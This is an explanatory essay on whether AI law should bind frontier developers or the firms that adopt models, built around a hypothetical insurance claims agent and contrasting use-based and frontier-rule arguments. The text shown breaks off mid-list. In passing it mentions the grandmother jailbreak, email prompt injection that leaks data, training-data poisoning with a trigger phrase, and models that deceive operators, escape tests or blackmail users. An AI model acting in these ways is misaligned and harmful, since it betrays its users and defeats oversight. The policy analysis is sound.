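# Regulating AI where it is adopted or where it is developed

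## The points at which a rule can apply to AI

AI regulation places legal duties on people and organisations that make or use artificial intelligence, and lawmakers have to decide which of them to bind. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Many thousands of other organisations build those models into products, or buy the products and use them in hospitals, banks and public agencies. Frontier rules are legal duties that apply to the most capable models or to the companies that train them, however the models are later used. Adoption-stage rules are legal duties on those who build a model into a product, connect it to tools or use it in a particular activity. Few people in the dispute want only one kind of rule. They disagree about which kind should be the main one, given that governments have few technical staff and little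 time.

### From a trained model to a refused claim

A rule could apply at different points in this hypothetical case. A company trains a general model. A software firm uses it to build an agent that processes health-insurance claims, and an insurer in Colorado buys the agent. Some months later the insurer refuses to pay for a customer's back operation.

A model is the trained network itself, before anyone places it in a product, and the developer is the company that trains it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that some thirty governments helped to oversee, describes how developers make a model. In pre-training, the network learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with further examples and with rewards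 for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer chooses the data, decides which requests the model should refuse, runs the tests and sets the terms of release. It knows more than anyone else about how the model was made and how it performed in testing, but it does not know who will later rely on the model, such as an insurer in Colorado. A law could require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities, guard the model against theft, or report to a government office before release. It could also cover internal deployment, the developer's use of its own models inside the company, which can begin well before the public has access. Not every law does. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models in research or prototyping from the term "general-purpose AI model" until they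 reach the market.

A model on its own cannot pay or refuse anything. The software firm is the integrator, a firm that builds a product or agent on a model that another company trained. Its product is an AI system, which consists of a model and its instructions, tools, data, permissions and interface. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

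To build the claims agent, the firm writes standing instructions, adds software that breaks each claim into steps, and installs two connectors, which are plugins or similar links that let a model read data or act in other software. One connector gives the model access to medical records and the other sends payments. These additions make the product an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission treats a typical agent as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model.

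The integrator makes many decisions that the developer never sees. It decides whether the agent can refuse a claim or must pass doubtful ones to a person, how many years of records the agent can open, and how large a payment can go out without a signature. It knows what the product is for and can test it on thousands of old claims, but it knows only what the developer publishes or writes into a contract about the model's training. A law could require the integrator to run those tests, limit the agent's permissions, keep logs, and tell buyers where the product performs badly.

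The insurer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It chooses which claims go to the agent and how many clerks check the results, and it holds the records of refusal rates and complaints. It usually cannot explain why the model produced a particular answer. Insurance law applied to the insurer before it bought any AI, and a sectoral regulator (a public body that oversees one field, such as insurance, medicines or aviation) already supervises it. New laws can add further duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions including claims adjudication. A deployer will then have 30 days after an adverse outcome to give the customer a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New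 Framework*.

The customer knows their own medical history and knows that the insurer will not pay, but the fault could lie at any point in the process that led to the refusal. The model may have misread a surgeon's abbreviation, which better training might have prevented. The connector may have fetched only two years of records and missed an earlier injury. Or the agent may have flagged the claim as doubtful, as its makers intended, and a clerk with four hundred files to clear refused it. Testing the model before release would at best catch the misreading. Requiring the insurer to have a person review refusals might catch all three faults, if that person has the time and the full record.

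"Adoption-stage" therefore covers two activities, integration and final use. People who argue about regulating "use" often picture only the insurer, while those who argue for frontier rules picture the developer. Neither group pictures the software firm, though that firm made several of the decisions that could have led to the claim's denial, so neither may defend a rule on a product's maker. Legal vocabulary makes this worse. EU law calls the software firm a "provider", the same word it uses for the company that trained the model. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the official summary of the state's act, the "developer" is the maker of the decision tool. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's note, points out that the provider of the model and the provider of the system can be different companies, with obligations at both levels. They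 can also be the same company, as when OpenAI puts its own models into ChatGPT.

### What a rule can attach to, and when

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares three targets for a rule: the model, the use and the company. Its example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill that covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Its example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected someone's access to services such as insurance. The Texas bill would clearly have covered the claims agent.

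Financial regulation already applies some rules to companies rather than products. A large bank has duties because of its size, whichever products it sells, whereas drug law applies first to each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a medicine does not usually become more dangerous because of something the firm does after it leaves the factory, but a lapse inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. They think frontier AI companies resemble banks in this respect. Their paper also distinguishes what triggers a rule from what the rule requires. The two need not match, so someone can object to a rule's trigger without objecting to its duties. SB 1047, for example, was triggered by a property of the model, but the duties it imposed, such as writing a safety plan, fell on the company.

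A fourth target is society's defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Most proposals for advanced AI act on the early stages, for example through nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The paper calls for more work on the later stages, because falling training costs will let more people obtain capable models. For example, a criminal might use a model to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot such emails, restrict who opens sensitive files, and leave false documents on its servers for a thief to find, all without knowing which model the criminal used. Measures like these build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm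 and recover from it. For the insurance customer, the equivalent might be a fast independent appeal that gets the operation paid for while the companies argue over who was at fault for the refusal.

Rules also differ in whether the state acts before or after harm occurs. Licences, mandatory tests and impact assessments apply beforehand, so they depend on somebody foreseeing the failure. Liability and fines apply afterwards. They depend on somebody tracing the failure, which in the insurance case means getting evidence from three companies, and on the defendant being able to pay. The two kinds overlap because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, penalties after the fact are largely meant to discourage the conduct beforehand. SB 1047 combined the two, with safety plans required in advance and money damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to catastrophe.

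Other fields routinely regulate different parties at different stages. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, give the example of medicines, where the manufacturer must show that a drug is safe enough before selling it, the doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. Aviation also has separate duties for the aircraft manufacturer, the airline and the pilot. These examples show that a government need not choose between regulating a technology and regulating its uses. They do not settle how much AI law should regulate at each stage, because the hazards of drugs and aeroplanes are far better understood than those of AI.

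### How the dispute formed

In July 2022 the British government wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and planned to leave this to existing regulators. ChatGPT appeared that November. According to Ritchie and colleagues, seeing one system do so many kinds of work persuaded a growing number of people that rules on particular uses might not be enough. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models, as part of a wider set of policies. Critics replied that this would centralise power and direct attention to speculative dangers. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the idea that summer with supporters and sceptics, thought a registry of large models was ready to build but most other requirements were not. They also warned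 that many harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems. In November 2023 governments including those of the United States and China met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

Legislators then tried both approaches. The EU had drafted its AI Act around uses, added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations in 2023, and brought the Act into force in August 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 the following month. Colorado had by then passed what the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the first US law with broad obligations on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI, but the state replaced that law in May 2026. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, three states now require frontier developers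 to have safety frameworks, and the Trump administration regularly holds back model releases on criteria it has not specified. In Congress, a draft bill of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech reported in *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Whether state laws still applied to a firm like the claims-agent builder could then depend on whether it counts as developing AI or using it. The bill's sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group complained that it does too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate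 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### The facts on which the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for a given amount of growth, but much of it is about facts.

The choice of where to regulate AI depends partly on how fast it spreads. Many economists and policymakers regard AI as a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines these as technologies that spread to most sectors, keep improving, and make further inventions easier. Electricity is the standard example. Diffusion is the spread of such a technology through an economy, measured by how many use it and how intensively. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean a capability becoming available to users. A developer can offer a new model to the whole world in an afternoon,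 while an insurer may need years to rebuild its claims department around it. Sectoral regulators have time to learn from early cases if the timing of harm depends on that slower process, but not if availability alone is enough, as it may be for a criminal who needs only a login.

People also disagree about where harm originates. The refused operation arose from how three companies assembled and ran a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan have other dangers in mind, such as a tendency to deceive that a model acquires during training and that the insurer could neither detect nor repair. Both kinds of harm are possible, and the disagreement is over how common and severe each will be.

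The choice of where to apply a rule also depends on where a system's capability comes from. If the claims agent owes most of its power to its connectors and surrounding software, a test of the bare model will understate what the agent can do, and the integrator becomes the more important target. Non-model gains are increases in what an AI system can do that do not come from a better base model. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power during use. This finding gives only limited support to adoption-stage rules, because developers do much of the post-training themselves.

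The remaining question is how well a rule can be enforced at each point. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, few enough for one office to know them all, whereas there are too many deployers for any agency to visit. But a deployer such as an insurer can lose its licence and has customers who complain, while a developer can arrange its work to stay below a regulatory threshold. Toner and Fist compare this problem to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to move their money in smaller amounts.

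## The case for regulating AI where it is used

An insurer might use the same AI model to turn scanned letters into text in its post room and to decide who gets a back operation in its claims department. A mistake in the post room wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a mistake in claims can affect a patient's treatment. People who want to regulate use argue that, because the model is the same in both jobs, a single rule for it will be too strict for the post room or too lax for claims. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known defenders of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object even to "high-risk" labels for whole fields such as insurance, because danger may vary more between tasks within a field than between fields.

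### Why supporters look past the model

The point also holds for crime. Like Bernardi and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of deceptive emails sent to a company's staff. A marketing department might ask a model for much the same email. Only the attacker's own code, which links the email to the other steps of the attack, shows what it is for, and the model has no access to that code. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where attacks arrive, such as in mail filters and browsers.

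Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the argument more generally in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals by Anderljung and colleagues for standards and licences. He wrote that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. In his view, the only way to come close is to deny people direct access to the model and let them use it only through a narrow service that the developer controls. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI start-ups, gives an everyday example in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*. A spammer and a genuine customer may both ask for help with a product review, and Ng does not know how a model could tell them apart. He approves of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection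 agency, for pursuing fake reviews without pursuing the makers of models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that a certifier would have to predict what a system might do with a tool that did not yet exist.

No test of a model can guarantee safety, but safeguards in the model may be worth having anyway, and the evidence on that question has changed since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called refusal training "extremely brittle" and thought the weakness inherent, though they granted that the training slows casual attackers. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic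 was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, a difference that large suggests that developers have real control over how easily others can misuse a model, at least when the request looks harmful. Safeguards in the model cannot prevent misuse when the request looks harmless, such as one for a marketing email.

If the danger of an AI system depends on the setting where it is used, the duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever can observe that setting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic. It did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, information that would be missing when a warning was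 useful. Hospitals could notice the missed cases, but the flaw was in the design, so the example supports placing a duty on the product's maker at least as much as on the hospital.

Much of the law that binds deployers already exists. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), a policy statement from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices, and points out that none of them makes an exception for AI. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim is in breach whether a clerk or an AI agent refused it. Perault compares AI to a hammer, because courts punish people who attack others with hammers but lawmakers have no special rules for making them. Lawmakers do have special rules for making medicines and aircraft, so the comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far a frontier model resembles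 a hammer.

The last part of the argument is that laws on model development favor large companies. Perault argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law of this kind, but a start-up cannot. In April 2024, Howard made the same complaint about liability for model makers, which he thought only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could survive (reproduced in Willison 2024). A size threshold partly answers this objection, since a small firm would never have trained a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover.

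A threshold would not address Howard's larger worry that a licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology there is. He also thinks model controls would fail against the very people they should stop. Model files are easy to copy, and Howard put the price of training a model in 2023 at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could easily afford. On this view, controls keep ordinary researchers out and leave full access to the rich and to thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on one model, a single vulnerability exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

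When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued that an AI system's risk depends on where it is used. In his veto message, he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill would have imposed strict standards on a large model doing basic work, while exempting a smaller, specialised model that might be just as dangerous. Newsom still wanted some rules for developers. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a narrower law on frontier developers.

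His point about setting applies better to a wrongly refused insurance claim than to the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed. A developer may provide the same model to ten thousand careful hospitals and to one person who wants to attack a power grid, and the hospitals' harmless use does not reduce what the attacker can do.

### How much law they want

People who agree on use as the target want very different amounts of regulation.

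Perault wants the least new regulation. He would enforce existing law, train prosecutors to build cases that involve AI, and help agencies share information. He thinks any new law should address a risk for which there is evidence, and its benefits should exceed its costs, including any harm to competition. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if developers have few duties. That is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them, since people without such investments make several of the same ones. Ng takes a similar position but welcomes new laws against particular abuses, such as the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes.

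Howard would go somewhat further. He supports the EU's idea of regulating high-risk applications, and he proposes requiring anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, to disclose it. Some connections would also need safety checks and an audit beforehand. This is strictly a rule on adoption, and it would bind integrators, whom Perault hardly mentions.

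Civil-rights and consumer advocates often want much more. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law backed Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which would have required evaluations for discrimination before and after an algorithm is deployed in decisions about jobs, housing or credit. Some scholars want rules that extend beyond software. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues for regulating the whole chain of risk in a use case and strengthening the structural constraints that limit harm. For the refused operation, that could mean rules on the agent's permissions, the clerk's workload and the customer's right of appeal. An essay at Tech Policy Press, *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation*, accepts general AI rules as a baseline and calls for Congress to add laws on particular uses.

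These people disagree more than the shared slogan "regulate use" suggests. Perault's complaint about compliance costs applies fully to use-based bills such as HB 1709 in Texas, because small deployers vastly outnumber small developers of frontier models. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes a critic who says that rules based on use may sound friendlier to markets but often cover far more activity than rules on a technology, citing the EU's AI Act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, and predicted that regulating use would end in paperwork for everyone and universal surveillance, whereas a laboratory could handle a technology rule by itself and leave its customers free.

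The post that quotes them calls this a serious misunderstanding. One good reason to doubt the promised freedom is that a law on models would not repeal insurance or discrimination law, so the insurer would still have its old duties. But the critics are right about cost. In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan add that use-based rules can also burden development by deterring developers' customers. Their own proposal excludes narrow systems, such as a program that only processes insurance claims.

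### Resilience against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from all of these in what they want the state to focus on. They accept that AI will help some people do terrible things, but they prefer resilience to nonproliferation as a response. They define nonproliferation to include licences to build or distribute powerful models, bans on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and export controls. They also count design choices, such as removing a dual-use ability from a model or stopping other firms from adapting it. All these measures place control as high up the chain as possible, with governments and developers, while resilience usually places it as low as possible, with deployers and users.

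Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects the general foundations of society, such as a free press. The second builds the capacity to govern, through research funding, technical staff in government and transparency duties on developers of high-stakes systems. The third includes early-warning systems, reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders to adopt AI. They think people on every side should support the first three groups. The fourth, which includes open model releases and a variety of competing regulators, is contentious. They say these policies would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

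They make an exception for transparency requirements on developers. They doubt that policymakers can settle the other disagreements by compromise, since a measure that contains one danger can worsen another. They also think probability estimates have no adequate basis when nothing similar has happened before. They ask for policies that still do some good if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and for restraint where reasonable people reject the justification for a restriction. Ohm (2026), in *The New "Normal"*, a review in the legal journal Jotwell, thinks their most important contribution is to put the burden of proof on those who claim that AI will be unlike every earlier technology.

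That allocation of the burden is open to challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome, but frontier rules mostly concern outcomes far from the median, much as home insurance covers fires that homeowners don't expect. If nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, a low estimate is unjustified too. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that resilience also protects against unlikely disasters, which is true of some disasters if the defences are in place.

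In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but he thought its dangers abnormal because capabilities emerge that even developers did not expect. He concluded that governments might have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied for the Knight First Amendment Institute that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on what society does to help the defenders. They clarified that, because an attacker has no organisation to retrain, this argument does not rely on slow adoption, a point that readers of their first essay often miss.

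The reply also defines an "extraordinary" intervention by three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting activity because of harm that people anticipate and have not yet seen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

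An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but each one it has means it needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing before release as low on the scale of extraordinary interventions and consider chip export controls modest. Requiring a licence for every new model would be high on that scale.

The marks are useful, but they do not always favour rules on use. SB 1047 lacks the third mark, because California's legislature passed it through the ordinary process. Compulsory impact assessments for deployers are also precautionary. The second mark works only for misuse, because when a model deceives its operators or breaks out of a test, the company that trained it is directly involved.

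For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would pay security experts to find flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, where few now look. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which works whether or not the attacker used AI. They also argue that society has already adapted to similar tools. Automated programs have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and although anyone could download them, defenders made better use of them than attackers did. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, could build a sophisticated exploit from start to finish without help, and Fasano and colleagues call it the first model able to do so.

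### How many months a restriction can buy

Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection to nonproliferation is that it gains little time. They write that the gap between the frontier and what anyone can obtain is "at most a few months, not years". Several groups measure one version of that gap, the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, has tracked the average lag in its collection *Open-weight models* and in a later analysis using its own capabilities index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, also from Epoch AI) covers the lag in hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by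 the length of the tasks they can complete.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Overall capability, best open model | 93 days |
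| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Overall capability, best US open model | 177 days |

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that public questions can end up in training data. Raschka also measures the lag from when a closed model becomes publicly available, and a laboratory may have had the same capability in private for some time before that.

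Even so, every estimate is under a year, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restricting closed models alone would cause a delay of only months. A longer delay would require governments to control open models as well. The best open model on Raschka's list, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped its release. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

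Even a delay of a few months can be useful, depending on what people do with it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind.

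After developers find a flaw, the fix still has to reach every machine. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and that it did so for six releases. A defender with automatic updates might install the fixes within days, but a hospital with old equipment and two technicians may need far longer than any lag in the table. The places that most need resilience would therefore also benefit most from delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this argument, saying that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

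### Harms that use-based rules may miss

Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The events of 2026 make the simple form of this argument hard to maintain. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments inside AI companies that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models, so there was no adopter, such as an insurer or hospital, to regulate.

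Defenders of use-based rules can reply that an experiment with internet access is a use, and that the developer was the deployer. This is reasonable, but accepting it means that the rule would apply to frontier companies before release, and no sectoral regulator supervises AI laboratories the way an insurance regulator supervises insurers.

Critics also say that a list of regulated uses will always be out of date. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* argues that such a list fails to address misuse across many fields at once, rapid progress, and systems that evade control. The group wants a central regulator whose requirements increase with a model's capabilities. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliament that nobody could count all the uses of ChatGPT, and that regulating extreme risks one use at a time would be a losing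 game of whac-a-mole.

Howard and the *Fortune* commentary both argue that nobody can certify a model because nobody can list its uses. That argument holds for some dangers but not others. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, it can do so for every customer, and testing it once before release takes less work than monitoring them all. Misreading surgeons' abbreviations, however, matters almost only in a claims department, and only a test there will show how much. The commentary proposes continuous evaluation in real conditions, which would find the misread abbreviations but might find the pathogen risk only after someone had exploited it.

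Resilience also depends on the capacity of the state. It needs legislation, money, cooperation across agencies, early-warning systems, and someone to get information quickly to schools and power companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks", and they call its record on resilience underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They suspect that this weakness makes extraordinary measures tempting, since a president can act against a few companies without Congress or a dozen agencies.

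Their answer is to repair ordinary policymaking, because the country will also need it for the next technology, and because a society that relied on restrictions would be unprepared if a breakthrough made training cheap. This is a strong reason to start work on resilience now, but it is less helpful to an official who must decide this year whether a model may go on sale while the hospitals are still waiting for their money. For that official, a rule that one office can enforce against ten companies still has an advantage, even if the opposing argument is good.

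Weak deployers are a similar problem for the case for regulating use, which assumes that a deployer knows its setting and can act on that knowledge. In Ohm's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor's own 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, describes how opportunistic sellers push overhyped tools on buyers without technical training at underfunded institutions. Their 2025 essay mentions New York City's chatbot, which was evidently not tested enough and told businesses to break the law, even though the city knew its own rules better than any developer could.

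Fines on such institutions may take money from the budgets that could pay for better testing. Ohm would also have preferred less reliance on resilience and more attention to the few companies whose market power AI will strengthen. The proposal to regulate the whole chain of risk offers one alternative to these fines. A duty on the firm that sells a tool to five hundred school districts applies once, to the party that has the engineers.

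## The case for regulating frontier developers

Supporters of frontier rules extend the school-district argument from a product's maker to the developer of its underlying model. The makers of the school tool and the Colorado insurer's claims agent may both have built on the same model, trained by another company. If that model follows hostile instructions hidden in a document, both products will have that flaw.

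The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues is still the fullest statement of the case. It accepts that rules for particular sectors are useful. But those rules bind easily identified organizations, such as hospitals and power companies, while the worst misuse may come from criminals and hostile governments, which no sectoral regulator supervises.

### Three problems with waiting for use

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Such abilities would include helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. They say "could" because many of the duties they propose apply before anyone knows what the model can do. In 2023 they thought no released model had reached that level.

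Anderljung and colleagues call one difficulty the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error tends to fall smoothly as its developer adds data and computing power, but a particular skill may improve abruptly. Researchers have seen such jumps in modular arithmetic and in answering questions in Persian, though others dispute how abrupt they are. Users also discover abilities that the developer missed. In a follow-up article in January 2024, Anderljung and colleagues recalled that outside researchers had access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone found how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. A legislator who lists dangerous uses on the day of release may therefore leave out an important one.

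The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control a model once people are using it. In April 2023 a user got instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother who recited them as a bedtime story. An attacker can also hide commands in an email, and an AI email assistant that follows them may send its owner's data to the attacker. The 2023 paper acknowledges that harm may depend on a setting the developer cannot see, a point Narayanan and Kapoor later pressed. But the follow-up article concludes that, because safeguards sometimes fail, developers may have to build some models without certain abilities, for example by leaving out part of the training data.

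The proliferation problem arises because training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people can misuse a model than could make it. They can get it through open release, imitation or theft. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites. The problems are worse in combination, because a developer may overlook a dangerous ability and publish the weights, and by the time somebody finds the ability, criminals have copies.

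### From shared standards to licences

The paper proposes a public process for writing safety standards, better information for regulators (through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers) and some means of enforcement. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, and would give outside experts enough time and access to check. The results would then determine how the developer could release the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes:

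| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Releases it without extra frontier restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and watches for new dangers, perhaps for a year |
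| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Checks who the users are, limits further training and prohibits some applications |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withholds it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

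After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment every three months or so, because new tools and techniques can make an old model more dangerous. The developer would also need to be able to withdraw the model quickly. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, because nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

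The paper's enforcement options range from voluntary certification, which it says would probably fall short, to fines and licences. It says licensing might be excessive for the systems of 2023. For the riskiest future models, the follow-up by Anderljung and colleagues suggests a "safety case", in which the company has to persuade the regulator that the risk is acceptable. They put the burden of proof on the company because the industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator.

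Narayanan and Kapoor object that some of these dangers are speculative, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero and further observation could settle the matter. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results, as the most speculative danger they discuss. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that uncertainty about AI is more like uncertainty about nuclear war, which no measurement will remove.

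Supporters of frontier rules do not need to show that the risks are more than speculative. If a risk is uncertain, the sensible response is to pay for research into it, and AI developers control the models that researchers would need to study. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of speculative risk therefore supports compulsory testing and disclosure, though it gives little support to licences. The objection that the risks are speculative has also lost force for hacking. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 article urging Britain's Labour party to regulate, Ritchie admits that the case in 2024 relied heavily on hypothetical abilities, but argues that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model ended that reliance.

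### Faults that only the developer can repair

Since 2023, supporters have put more weight on how many products depend on one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an AI system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker might plant text in its training data that makes it malfunction months later, when a particular phrase appears. Products across the economy could then fail together, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the same dependence but want a greater variety of models. Variety would limit the damage from any one fault, though it would not help anyone find it.

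The insurer can limit the claims agent's permissions and have clerks check its refusals, but it cannot search the training data for planted text. Because it rents the model, it also cannot retrain it to remove the effects of that text or a tendency to deceive that arose in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if an AI system blackmails or defrauds its users, a rule that binds those users makes little sense.

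Ritchie also counts models starting sexual conversations with children among the harms that only developers can mitigate. That goes too far, because the maker of a homework app can check ages and filter the model's output. An integrator with the staff and data can even retrain an open-weight model. But each of these fixes protects only one product, and the fault remains in the model that other customers use.

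### Harm before anyone adopts the model

Suppose the developer of the model behind the insurer's claims agent finishes training a successor in March and plans to sell it from September. Until then, the insurer has nothing to comply with because it has no access to the new model. But the developer's engineers already use it to write software, watch for intruders on the company's network and help train the next model.

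Several things could go wrong in those six months:

- A thief copies the weights.
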